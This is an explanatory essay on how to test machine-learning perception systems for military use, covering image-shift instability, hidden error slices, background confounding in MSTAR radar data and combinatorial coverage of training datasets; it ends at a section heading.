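Later models are more stable, but a tiny change to an image can still change their output sharply. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) tested two large image models, DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, by imitating a slight turn of the camera, in which one column of pixels leaves the image and another enters. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures, answered "yes" when asked whether an image contained two monarch butterflies, and "no" after the image was moved two pixels. The probability the model assigned to its answer changed by a large amount, so this wasn't a borderline case. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani,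 Suglia and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of experiment on newer models and found that larger ones were more accurate but no more stable.

| Study | Model | Horizontal or vertical shift | Single shifts that change the answer | Images where at least one shift changes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifman and Weiss | DINOv2 | 1 pixel | 2.4% | 6.6% |
| Shifman and Weiss | OpenCLIP | 1 pixel | 5.6% | 14.6% |
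| Rosenfeld and colleagues | GPT-4o | Up to 16 pixels | 8% | 19% |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Up to 16 pixels | 7% | 17% |
| Wani and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-2B | Small shifts | 6.2% | 16.8% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the first two models label images and the others answer questions. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are also no longer current. A different design can reduce the weakness. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, redesigned an image model so that it filters its signals before discarding points. The share of images whose label stayed the same after a random whole-pixel shift rose from 91.4 to 99.5 percent, while accuracy stayed at about 82 percent. The redesign requires extra computation and does not address changes in light or pose.

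Viewing angle, unlike a one-pixel shift, is a common test factor, and the ship tests of the precision-guided weapon used four angles. In *Not all Views are Created Equal*, Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for angles at which a small camera movement sharply changes a model's internal description of an object. For household objects, the top five guesses of CLIP, a widely used model, included the right category 69 percent of the time at stable angles, 43 percent at unstable angles that were merely unusual, and 3 percent at unstable angles that hid the object's shape, as when a painting is seen edge-on. A person would also struggle with the edge-on painting, so learning explains only part of the drop. Whatever the cause, a curve fitted through four angles could easily miss the drop.

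Other responses look more orderly. *ContextShift* (2026) compared five object detectors and reported an average robustness score of 0.94 when objects were moved within the scene and 0.81 when they were made smaller. Apparent size depends largely on range, which testers already vary.

According to the developmental test office's guidebook, designed experiments tend to overestimate how predictable a learned system is, because they assume a continuous response and use the scatter at tested points to bound the error between them. The office still thinks they may be adequate for average performance, but it wants a separate search for the worst cases. On its website, in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the office makes the broader claim that "traditional test design and strategy may be insufficient," with a general argument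 but no test results. The image-shift experiments support the guidebook's point that responses can be discontinuous, though none of them involved a weapon.

### Failures that need several conditions at once

Fractional designs assume that high-order interactions are weak. For radar detection, there is a physical reason to expect that only a few factors, such as the target's radar cross-section, have strong effects. A learned model's weaknesses also depend on what was in its training data. A dataset may contain plenty of examples each of snow, white vehicles and low sun, but hardly any with all three together.

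*CB-SLICE* (2026) describes a model that had to add two digits shown in an image and failed on the pair (2, 2) because the dataset had too few such pairs. Knowing how the model handled a 2 on the left and a 2 on the right separately would not have revealed the problem. This interaction involves only two factors, but having too few examples of a combination could also produce interactions among more factors.

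Suppose the vehicle detector fails 80 percent of the time when snow, a white vehicle and a low sun occur together, and never otherwise. A full factorial design has eight cells, and failures occur in only one. A half fraction that includes this cell has three others, each with just one of the conditions. In this half fraction, each condition appears to raise the failure rate by 40 points on its own, but its true average effect is 20 points. A model with only main effects would then predict a 40 percent failure rate for white vehicles in snow under a high sun, where the detector never fails. The other half fraction is just as well balanced, but it omits the bad cell and shows no failures.

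### A recurring scene inside one cell

Designed experiments treat whatever the planners don't control as noise. Imagine that the detector always misses a truck when a pylon's shadow falls across its hood, and that such scenes make up 5 percent of one test cell. If testers draw 30 scenes at random from that cell, the probability that none has the shadow is

0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21

With three runs per cell, as in the land tests of the precision-guided weapon, the probability of missing the problem is 0.86. Testers would need 59 scenes in each cell where they wanted to bring that probability below 0.05. With 30 runs, they would see exactly one failure about a third of the time, and one failure in 30 looks like ordinary scatter. If the test range has no pylons, they will miss the problem however many runs they make.

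The runs must also be independent, which here means that each one uses a new scene. Thirty runs over only five scenes miss the shadow with probability 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77. It is easy to mistake repeated views of one scene for independent runs when testing with cameras, because a short video contains hundreds of nearly identical frames.

Researchers call such a group an *error slice*. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines it as a coherent subset of inputs whose average error exceeds the overall average by more than a set margin. Real slices can be close to the imagined one in size. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) identified a slice of 11,726 images, among about 200,000 photographs of people, on which a model's error rate was 62 percent. The descriptions that best matched the slice were of bands and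 vocalists. Outside this slice and four smaller ones, the error rate was 1.5 percent. The large slice held 6 percent of the images but, by these figures, nearly two-thirds of the errors. A planner would be unlikely to have listed musicians as a factor, and finding the slice took far more images than any operational test has runs.

### What random sampling rescues

A designed experiment can still give valid estimates when scenes differ in hidden ways, because randomization does not require the uncontrolled variation to be pure chance. If testers draw the scenes in each cell at random from field conditions, the sampling makes the results random, even when the model's response to every scene is fixed. The average in each cell is then an unbiased estimate of performance in that cell, and differences between cells are unbiased estimates of the factors' effects in the field.

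The number of pixels in an image does not affect the standard error of an estimated failure rate. If the true failure rate in a cell is 10 percent and testers draw 100 independent scenes, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 percentage points. After 30 successes in 30 random scenes, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the failure rate is about 9.5 percent, so the test does not rule out a failure that recurs in 5 percent of scenes, such as the pylon failure.

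MIT Lincoln Laboratory's (2021) advice to Pentagon evaluators relies on the same principle. A test set that represents the important characteristics of field data, and how often they occur, gives an unbiased estimate of the error on new inputs. Even the jumps under small shifts affect averages less than they affect single answers. Wani and colleagues counted 694 shifts that turned a right answer into a wrong one and 618 that did the reverse, so most of the changes canceled out.

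Conventional weapons also have hidden factors, such as the peculiarities of a particular hangar or the mixture of mines in a minefield, and testers have kept using designed experiments despite them. Porter and colleagues want to keep using them for learned systems too, but change how testers choose factors so that the existing statistics remain usable.

The reply is correct if the test conditions are a random draw from future battlefields, but that is hard to achieve. Testers usually choose from the roads, vehicles and weather available at a test range. MIT Lincoln Laboratory acknowledges that the true distribution is often unknown, and that the bias from guessing it wrongly is difficult to quantify. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Air Force, adds that simulation is the only way to collect data on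 situations that have not yet occurred. Without a random draw from the field, the 9.5 percent limit applies only to the test range.

A crew also can't learn from a correct average which scenes to avoid. If a 5 percent failure rate were pure chance, three independent looks at a truck would all fail about once in 8,000 times, but if the failures come from the pylon's shadow, all three looks fail together one time in 20. Adding looks, or a second sensor running the same model, therefore improves safety much less than a crew would expect from the average. An enemy who discovers the weakness can also make the rare scene common. Gilmore's complaint about overall averages thus applies within a single test cell too.

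Random scenes in the tested cells also add no direct evidence about the untested ones. To estimate performance there, analysts must still assume a smooth response and weak high-order interactions. Random sampling therefore protects a full factorial with many scenes per cell much better than it protects a small fractional design, although the small design made the method affordable.

These estimates also apply only to the version of the system that testers tried. Retraining a model to recognize trucks beside pylons may change its answers on scenes it used to get right. Freeman and Wach (2023), in *Digital Engineering Enhanced T&E of Learning-Based Systems*, write that feeding a system inputs and recording its outputs works well for traditional systems that stay the same, but is much harder to rely on when models adapt or change quickly. They hypothesize that testers would need fewer samples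 if they had access to the model, and fewer still if they also had its training data and algorithms. Their 2023 project laid the groundwork for measuring this reduction but had not yet measured it on a realistic system.

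## Can a handful of operational factors describe what a perception model sees?

In the mid-1990s, radar engineers began sorting the conditions under which an image is taken into factors, and researchers still test recognition software on the images those engineers collected. The images come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines echoes gathered along an aircraft's flight path into a picture of the ground, in any weather, day or night. Recognition software then decides whether a small cutout, called a *chip*, shows a T-72 tank, a truck or a clump of trees. Of all perception problems, this one has the longest record of attempts to describe its inputs with a short list of conditions.

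### Operating conditions in the MSTAR program

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the Air Force Research Laboratory ran the Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition program, or MSTAR. Its engineers used the term *operating condition* for anything that changes how a vehicle looks to the radar. Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, in *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, sort the conditions in the public MSTAR data into three groups:

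| Group | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Target | Vehicle type, version, individual vehicle, attached equipment, position of turret, gun and hatches |
| Sensor | Depression angle (how steeply the radar looks down), added noise |
| Environment | Which of two collections, in Alabama in 1995 or Florida in 1996 |

*Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (El-Darymli, Gill and colleagues, 2016) defines *standard* operating conditions as those close to the conditions in the training data, and *extended* ones as those that differ from them. The boundary therefore depends on what the software was trained on. A depression angle of 30 degrees is standard for software trained at 30 degrees and extended for software trained at 15. In the guided rocket test, by contrast, the meaning of low altitude did not depend on what the engineers had practiced on.

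MSTAR's engineers hoped to escape this dependence by predicting a vehicle's radar image from a model and adjusting the prediction to the conditions. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996) argued in *MSTAR extended operating conditions* that software that matches new images against stored measurements can handle only the conditions under which those measurements were taken. Today's networks also learn from stored measurements, though they can generalize to some extent. In *MSTAR evaluation methodology* (Ross and Mossing, 1999), the program's evaluators listed "extensibility", roughly how far performance carries beyond the training conditions, among the ideas the program had helped to develop.

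The list of conditions is hard to complete. Dudgeon (1998) pointed out in *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation* that tank crews open hatches and vents, turn the turret, and attach or remove toolboxes, fuel drums, cables and shovels. Twelve such parts with two states each give 4,096 configurations. Combined with 360 one-degree headings, they give about 1.5 million combinations for one vehicle on one patch of ground. Dudgeon judged that the background varies even more and is harder to model.

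The public data cover little of this. They contain 17,096 target chips, but Wise and colleagues' counts for each condition show that the aircraft imaged only four of the 22 vehicles (excluding a geometric test object) at depression angles near 30 or 45 degrees. Turned turrets and open hatches appear only at those steep angles, so nobody can use the data to estimate the effect of an open hatch at 15 degrees.

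Part of the trouble was that testers changed one condition at a time from a baseline, such as a T-72 on grass with its turret forward. Higdon (2001) wrote in an Air Force thesis, *Utility of Experimental Design in Automatic Target Recognition Performance Evaluation*, that combinations were therefore "seldom, if ever, tested." Higdon proposed factorial designs and logistic regression instead, and demonstrated their advantages on results simulated from a formula with a few built-in factor effects. Such a simulation can show that a factorial design is efficient when a few factors matter, but not whether only a few matter for a real recognition system.

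### A classifier that recognizes the ground

Under the standard MSTAR protocol, software trains on radar images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and is tested on images taken at 15 degrees. Neural networks score about 99 percent. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blacked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-by-128 image, which left a frame of ground 16 pixels wide and no vehicle. A network trained on these frames still chose the correct vehicle from ten options 73.3 percent of the time.

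It could do so because the training and test chips show the same ground. In experimental design terms, the collection confounded vehicle type with where the vehicle stood. A table of target, sensor and environment conditions doesn't reveal this because it doesn't list each vehicle's patch of ground.

Shaya repeated the experiment on a much larger dataset, *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. Its three headings (targets, scenes and sensors) come from MSTAR. Most of the images were taken between 8 p.m. and 2 a.m., in light wind and without rain, so weather hardly varied. Shaya trained separate networks on the kind of input named in each row of the table below. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over three training runs.

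| What the network sees | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chip | 99.1 | 90.8 | 22.8 |
| Background only | 73.3 | 63.3 | 6.9 |
| Vehicle and the ground close to it | 98.5 | 87.3 | 30.8 |
| Guessing | 10.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The background rows show how much information the ground contains, which may differ from how much a network trained on whole chips relies on it. Belloni and colleagues, whose work Shaya reviews, came closer to measuring reliance. When they removed the ground from the chips, a trained classifier's accuracy fell from 98 to 33 percent, almost as low as when they hid the vehicle (27 percent). Some of that drop may be due to the blank surroundings, which are unlike anything in the training set.

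The figures for the same scenes are probably too high because some test chips have near-copies in the training set. The official split assigns chips to training and testing at random, although Shaya warns that chips of one vehicle at neighboring headings are near-duplicates.

The last column shows a more realistic test, in which networks trained on sandstone and bare soil had to recognize vehicles in a factory area, a town and woodland. The whole-chip network scored 96.8 percent on held-out chips from the training scenes, so the change of scene lowered its score by 74 points. Hiding most of the background recovered only 8 of those points. The background may account for more of the drop than that, because Shaya left a square 80 pixels wide visible, and the typical vehicle's bounding box fills less than a third of it. Even so, a new scene changes several things at once, and the experiment isolates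 only the background.

Pretraining on radar images didn't help. SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 of them, matched the ordinary network's 99.1 percent on whole MSTAR chips, but scored 79.2 percent on the background alone, compared with the ordinary network's 73.3 percent. It scored 16.8 percent on whole chips in the new scenes. A test plan confined to standard conditions would have rated the two networks equal, even though SARATR-X classified more chips correctly from the background alone.

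### What a change of viewing angle costs

Depression angle is the kind of factor that test planners like, because it is a single number and the flight path sets it. Shaya trained networks at some of four angles and tested them at the others, always with 230 chips per vehicle type. These are the percentages correct for networks trained at one angle:

| Trained at | Tested at 15° | At 30° | At 45° | At 60° |
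|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | – | 54.6 | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| 30° | 58.5 | – | 71.0 | 30.0 |
| 45° | 47.4 | 71.9 | – | 41.6 |
| 60° | 29.7 | 38.7 | 49.8 | – |

Over all 28 combinations of training angles and a new test angle, average accuracy was 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent when it was 30 degrees away and 26 percent when it was 45 degrees away. Training at angles on both sides of the test angle hardly helped. Tested at 45 degrees, a network trained at 30 degrees scored 71.0 percent and one trained at 30 and 60 degrees scored 71.3 percent.

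The strongest radar evidence for a short factor list concerns average accuracy. By a calculation from Shaya's published results, the gap to the nearest training angle explains about half of the variation in average accuracy among the 28 combinations, and the gap and the test angle together explain nearly nine-tenths. So, at least in this dataset, two numbers that a tester knows before the flight predict the averages well.

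The factors predict results on individual images much less well. If the 28 combinations were equally common, the differences among them would account for about 8 percent of the variance in whether a chip is classified correctly. As with the four failure rates in the earlier example, the low figure doesn't count against the factors, but a tester who knows only the angle can't tell which vehicles a network will get wrong.

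Another of Shaya's experiments is more troubling for test planners. In it, the network had training images of most vehicle types at the test angle but lacked them for a few. At a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy on those few was 9.0 percent, compared with 22.4 percent when no vehicle type had training images at that angle. The network assigned most of the unfamiliar-looking chips to types it had seen from that angle. The test cell has the same vehicles at the same angle in both cases, so adding training images of other vehicles can lower accuracy in a cell that those images don't cover.

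### Omitting a condition from training

If a factor's effect depends on the training data, one way to find the important factors is to change the training data on purpose. Lanus and Freeman, in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, describe such an experiment, called systematic inclusion/exclusion, which they and their colleagues ran on satellite images of aircraft. It has five steps:

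1. Assemble a common test set that contains every combination of factor levels under study.
2. Pick one combination and build a training set that leaves it out.
3. Train a new model from scratch, with the same amount of data, the same architecture and the same settings as all the others.
4. Divide the common test set into images that contain the omitted combination and images that don't, and compare the model's performance on the two parts.
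5. Repeat this for every combination, and check statistically which omissions made a difference.

Some conditions are hard for any model, so the comparison in step 4 alone could make a difficult condition look like one missing from training. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024) used a logistic regression with separate terms for whether the test images contained the condition and whether training had covered it. Each p-value in the table is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the omission had no effect. Precision is the share of the model's detections that are real aircraft, and recall is the share of real aircraft that it detects.

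| Factor | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Image resolution | 0.030 | 0.024 |
| Biome (type of natural environment) | 0.0002 | 0.0007 |
| Hour of day | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Season | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Viewing angle away from vertical | 0.64 | 0.24 |

Lanus and Freeman conclude that resolution, biome and hour affect both precision and recall, that season affects only recall, and that viewing angle affects neither. The evidence is strong for biome and hour. With ten comparisons, a cautious analyst would require a p-value below 0.005, and only those two factors pass. The case for season is weak, and p-values of 0.04 for recall and 0.15 for precision are no reason to think that it affects only recall.

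P-values don't measure how many aircraft the model would miss. The result for viewing angle may be due to a narrow range of angles in the images or too little data. It doesn't hold for radar, where a change of angle cut accuracy by more than half. Each sensor, and perhaps each model, therefore needs its own list of factors.

The method usefully replaces guesses about which factors matter with an experiment, but it requires a lot of computing and access to the training process. Five factors with four levels each have 160 pairs of levels, which means 160 rounds of training. A tester who receives only the finished system can't use the method. It also ranks only the factors that somebody recorded. If the aircraft in the images nearly always stand on runways and the model has learned to rely on runways, leaving out each season in turn won't reveal that.

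### Photographs with controlled or annotated factors

Ordinary photographs allow much larger experiments. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph household objects at home and told them which way to turn each object, which room to put it in and where to hold the camera. Recognition models of the time scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on the resulting 50,000 test pictures than on ImageNet, the standard collection of labeled web photographs.

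Rotation, background and viewpoint explain only part of the drop. Clutter in the frame also contributed, although nobody had planned to vary it. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset: Reanalysis and Correction*, noticed that many of the photographs show several objects, and recovered 10 to 15 points by running the models on the labeled object alone. By 2022 the best models, trained on very large sets of captioned images, no longer showed the drop and scored above 80 percent on ObjectNet.

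Instead of controlling factors, testers can annotate them afterwards. *ImageNet-X* (Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) annotates the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set. Annotators compared each image with typical images of the same class and marked which of 16 factors set it apart, including pose, background, lighting, size, texture and partial view. Across some 2,200 models, the same factors tended to be associated with errors, whatever the architecture or training method. This gives some support to using a standard list of factors, since those chosen for one model may also suit the next.

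The study also found that training with randomly altered colors made models more robust to changes in color and brightness but less robust to changes in pose. A program that fixes a model's weakness on one factor should therefore retest the model on the others.

Both studies compare averages. In *Small in-distribution changes in 3D perspective and lighting fool both CNNs and Transformers*, Madan, Sasaki and colleagues (2021) searched for individual failures within the tested range. They trained networks on half a million computer-rendered images, with camera positions and lights drawn evenly from fixed ranges. Then, starting from a correctly classified image, they used a program to search for a nearby camera position at which the network failed. They found one in 71 percent of cases by changing the camera settings less than 3.6 percent.

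This result is harder to dismiss than the one-pixel shifts described earlier, because a test planner would choose camera position as a factor and the training data covered it densely. However, a deliberate search for failures doesn't measure how often they occur. A network can be right at the great majority of camera positions and still have a failure close to most of them. Such failures may hardly affect average accuracy, but they matter a lot for a claim that the system works throughout a cell.

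### Errors that no recorded factor names

The best-known example of a factor missing from the records comes from medical imaging. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a drain, which shows up on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examined a model that looked for pneumothorax in chest X-rays. The probability that the model ranked a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients who already had a drain and 0.77 for those who did not.

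The untreated patients are the ones who need the diagnosis. Dividing the results by age, sex or type of scanner would not have exposed the problem, and the researchers could measure it only after a radiologist had labeled the drains. They called this *hidden stratification*, meaning that a class contains unlabeled subgroups on which the model performs very differently.

Slice discovery methods try to find such subgroups without anyone specifying them in advance. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a model trained on images and captions to turn each picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists. It then groups pictures with similar content on which the tested model makes similar errors, and searches for a phrase that describes each group. To test the method, the researchers planted known weaknesses in 1,235 trained models. Domino recovered 36 percent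 of the planted groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

So the method missed nearly two-thirds of the weaknesses known to exist. It is still worth running on test results, because it takes little effort and may suggest a factor for the next test, as the search that found bands and vocalists did. But if it finds nothing, that is weak evidence that no hidden group exists.

### Why a low intrinsic dimension does not supply factors

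There is a mathematical reason to hope that a short list might exist. Real photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, since nearly every random setting of the pixels looks like static. The *intrinsic dimension* of a set of images is the number of independent directions in which one can move from an image and still be among images of the same kind. Analysts estimate it by counting neighbors. If *N*(*r*) is the number of images within a small distance *r* of a given one, and the images lie near a surface of dimension *m*, then

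*N*(2*r*) / *N*(*r*) ≈ 2ᵐ

If doubling the distance around a data point takes in four times as many neighbors, that suggests the data have two dimensions, and eight times as many suggests three. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used a refined version of this idea to estimate that ImageNet has between 26 and 43 dimensions, depending on how many neighbors they used, although a color image at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers.

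Forty-odd factors would be manageable, because screening designs can estimate 43 main effects from 44 runs if interactions are negligible. But the figure of forty-odd is only a count of directions and doesn't identify them. The directions may also change from one image to the next, whereas a factor's levels must mean the same thing in every run. For example, one direction near a picture of a parked truck might correspond to turning the truck, but no such direction exists near a picture of a forest.

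The count also describes how images vary, and a model's errors may depend on something else. A shadow across a truck's hood adds almost nothing to the variation in a large image collection, yet it could determine whether a detector finds the truck. And testers cannot set a direction of image variation to a high or low level on a test range, as they would an operational factor.

### Where a short factor list helps

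The evidence supports using a short list of factors to estimate and compare average performance. Depression angle predicted the average accuracy of radar networks well, and biome and hour of day had clear effects on aircraft detection. A planner who varies factors like these when testing a vehicle detector will learn something about where it does better or worse, if the scenes in each cell are a fair sample.

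A list of factors can also show where training data are missing, if testers know what the data contained. They could then record each run's distance from the nearest training condition along with its factor levels. Shaya recommends publishing the distance in viewing angle with every accuracy figure, along with the model's scores on the background alone and the vehicle alone. Testers could have found the MSTAR problem quickly from the background score. Higdon had already urged testers to record more about each image, such as the contrast between the target and its surroundings and the number of pixels on the target. Testers can't set these values in advance, but they can include them in the regression.

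The list of factors is a poor basis for predicting performance in a new place. In Shaya's experiment, the network's accuracy in the three new scenes was 23.9, 22.2 and 20.0 percent, from more than 77,000 images. For predicting how the network will do in the next town, the sample size is closer to three than to 77,000, just as 96 passes over 16 targets gave a sample of 16 in the worst case. A plan with "urban" as a factor level needs several towns, and a limited budget is better spent on another town than on more pictures of the first.

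A model can perform well on average in every cell of a factorial design and still have a recurring failure within one, such as missing trucks in a pylon's shadow. To find such failures, testers need to search many more inputs than the design contains, and someone needs to look at the errors and work out what they have in common.

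## How can testers measure which combinations of conditions a dataset covers?

In the public MSTAR data, open hatches appear only in images taken at steep depression angles. A tester who checked one condition at a time would find both open hatches and shallow angles, and could easily miss that they never occur together. Testers can measure such gaps with *combinatorial coverage*, the share of possible combinations of *t* factor levels that appear in a dataset. Coverage for *t* = 2 counts pairs of levels, and coverage for *t* = 3 counts triples.

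### Covering arrays

The measure comes from software testing. Programs also have too many input combinations to test them all, but most of their failures require only a few conditions. LogiGear Magazine's *combinatorial software testing* describes the founding study, in which Wallace and Kuhn examined 15 years of recall data on medical devices. They found one error that required four conditions at once: a dose given on demand, 31 days elapsed, an unchanged pump time and a charged battery. Later studies of other applications found a similar pattern, and many faults required only a single setting. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (Katragadda, Cody and colleagues, 2023) reports that most software failures involve six or fewer interacting parameters.

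If every failure needs at most *t* conditions, testers only have to try every combination of *t* conditions. A *covering array* of strength *t* is a list of runs in which, for any *t* factors, every combination of their levels appears at least once.

These lists can be very short. Ten two-level factors have 1,024 cells and 45 × 4 = 180 pairs of levels, yet six runs cover all the pairs. In run 1, testers set every factor low. In the other five, they set each factor high in three runs and low in two, using a different one of the ten possible sets of three for each factor. Any two factors are both low in run 1. They are both high in at least one other run, because any two sets of three runs out of five overlap. Each is also high in a run where the other is low, because their sets differ.

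Covering arrays developed from the design of experiments. The four-run half fraction of the rocket test is one, because every pair of levels appears in it exactly once. A covering array doesn't need that balance, which is why it can be so small. But analysts can't use it to estimate effects, since six runs are too few to estimate ten main effects and an average. This is why Gilmore had a low opinion of such designs for weapons whose results vary from run to run.

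The saving grows with the number of factors. Eight factors with three levels each have 3⁸ = 6,561 cells but only 28 pairs of factors. Each pair has nine combinations of levels, so testers have 252 combinations to cover. Each run covers 28 of them, so testers need at least nine runs, and 15 are enough.

### Coverage of a dataset that already exists

Testers of a learned system often start with data that somebody else collected. They can still count what is there. If *D*ₜ is the set of *t*-way combinations that appear in dataset *D*, and *U*ₜ is the set of all valid ones, then

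CCₜ(*D*) = |*D*ₜ| / |*U*ₜ|

where the bars mean "the number of". Combinations that can't occur are not valid and don't count against the dataset. In slides from 2024, Lanus and colleagues illustrate the idea with four animals:

| Animal | Hair | Live birth | Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | No | Yes | Ocean |
| Wolf | Yes | Yes | Woods |
| Otter | Yes | Yes | Ocean |
| Owl | No | No | Woods |

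The three factors form three pairs, and each pair has four possible combinations of levels, which makes 12 combinations in total. The table includes all four combinations of hair and habitat, but it has no hairy animal that lays eggs and no egg-laying animal that lives in the ocean. It therefore covers 10 of the 12 combinations, or 0.83. Adding an echidna would cover the first missing combination, and adding a salmon would cover the second. The same four animals cover only 4 of the 8 possible combinations of all three factors, or 0.5.

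Coverage usually falls as *t*, the number of conditions in each combination, rises. In one of NIST's *Combinatorial coverage examples*, a set of spacecraft control tests that engineers had designed by conventional methods covered 94 percent of pairs, 83 percent of triples, 67 percent of four-way combinations and 54 percent of five-way ones.

A large dataset can have low coverage even for pairs of conditions. Freeman, Adams and colleagues (2024) generated two sets of 1.1 million radio signals each for *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness*, work sponsored by the test director's office. They drew center frequency, bandwidth and signal-to-noise ratio from their full ranges for one set, which had a pair coverage of 1.0, and from narrower ranges for the other, which had a pair coverage of 0.175.

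For a learned system, the more useful comparison is often between the training data and the data the system will meet. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced a measure for this, *set-difference coverage*. For a target dataset *T* and a source dataset *S*, it is

SDCCₜ(*T* \ *S*) = |*T*ₜ \ *S*ₜ| / |*T*ₜ|

which is the share of the target's combinations that never appear in the source. A value of 0 means that the source contains them all, and 1 means that it contains none. If the source is the four animals and the target is a salmon, one of the salmon's three pairs (egg-laying and ocean) is new, so the value is 0.33. In the other direction it is 0.8, because the salmon has only two of the animals' ten pairs. The order of the two datasets therefore matters a great deal.

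### Aircraft images from two halves of California

The best-known trial of the measure uses 32,000 satellite images of 20 by 20 pixels, a quarter of which show an airplane. Ahamed, Aggarwal and colleagues, in *ATTL* (2021), trained a network on the 21,151 images from Southern California. It scored 98 percent on images from that region and 92.2 percent on the 10,849 images from Northern California. A network trained on the northern images showed no such drop on the southern ones, although it had about half as many training images.

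The images came with no metadata except location, so the researchers used the pixels to compute 12 factors, the mean and variance of red, green, blue, hue, saturation and luminance. They divided each factor into three bins and paired each bin with both labels, "plane" and "no plane", which gives 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 pairs.

| | Southern images | Northern images |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs present, of 72 | 60 (83%) | 67 (93%) |
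| Pairs absent from the other region | 1 of 60 (2%) | 8 of 67 (12%) |

Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues argue in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* that testers could have predicted the lopsided result from the set difference. The set difference does match the direction of the result, but this is one comparison with two possible outcomes, so a random guess would have had an even chance of being right.

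The missing pairs also can't account for most of the drop. A fall from 98 to 92.2 percent on 10,849 images is about 630 extra errors. Fewer than 100 northern images contained a pair absent from the south, so even if the network got all of them wrong, more than 500 of the extra errors would be on images whose pairs it had all seen in training. The eight missing pairs seem more likely to result from some broader difference between the regions than to cause it.

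Ahamed and colleagues then used the gaps to choose images for retraining. When they added 395 northern images with unseen four-way combinations, accuracy rose to 96.5 percent, compared with 94.9 percent for 395 random northern images and 96.2 percent for 879 random ones. This is promising for anyone who pays for labels, but the comparison was not quite fair. The researchers removed the added images from the test set, so the targeted networks were not tested on those unusual images. The gain at 395 images is about 164 fewer errors, and the easier test could explain some or all of it. The researchers recognized the problem and proposed holding back some unusual images for testing.

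### Rotated digits

A study of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, comes closer to a controlled experiment. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) trained a network on upright digits and tested it on digits rotated by up to 90 degrees. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how much ink it has, and its position in a map produced with an autoencoder. This network compresses an image to a few numbers, called latent variables, and reconstructs the image from them. They reduced the 32 latent variables to two and divided the resulting square into 25 regions. Other researchers build covering arrays directly over latent variables.

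An image counts as covered in the table if all six of its pairs appeared in the training data. All figures are percentages.

| Rotation | Accuracy | Training pairs absent from test images | Test pairs absent from training images | Accuracy, covered images | Accuracy, uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95 | 4 | 7 | 96 | 81 |
| 30° | 75 | 6 | 5 | 76 | 51 |
| 45° | 44 | 9 | 10 | 49 | 18 |
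| 60° | 27 | 15 | 7 | 31 | 10 |
| 75° | 20 | 25 | 7 | 24 | 9 |
| 90° | 17 | 28 | 9 | 21 | 9 |

At every angle, the network did much worse on images that contained an unseen pair. This is the best evidence that testers can use coverage to identify difficult test cases before running the model.

It is much weaker evidence that coverage can show where a model is safe to use. Accuracy on fully covered images also fell from 96 to 21 percent, and at 30 degrees of rotation more than nine-tenths of all errors were on covered images. The study's reported correlation between coverage and accuracy uses the third column, the share of training pairs that the test images lack. A tester would worry about the reverse, field conditions absent from training, and that share stays between 5 and 10 percent with no clear trend. The correlation disappeared when the researchers left out the autoencoder factor, because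 the remaining factors, loops and ink, hardly change when a digit turns.

The study presents its results as a rebuttal of Li and colleagues, who had found no correlation between coverage and errors on natural images. The results concern input factors, so they can't refute that finding, which was about coverage of neurons inside the network. *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) had treated each artificial neuron as a factor with two levels, on and off, and generated inputs to cover pairs of neurons. The study's results do answer Li's other complaint, that most possible combinations are unnatural, because set-difference coverage counts only combinations that occur in real data.

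### Learning better factors

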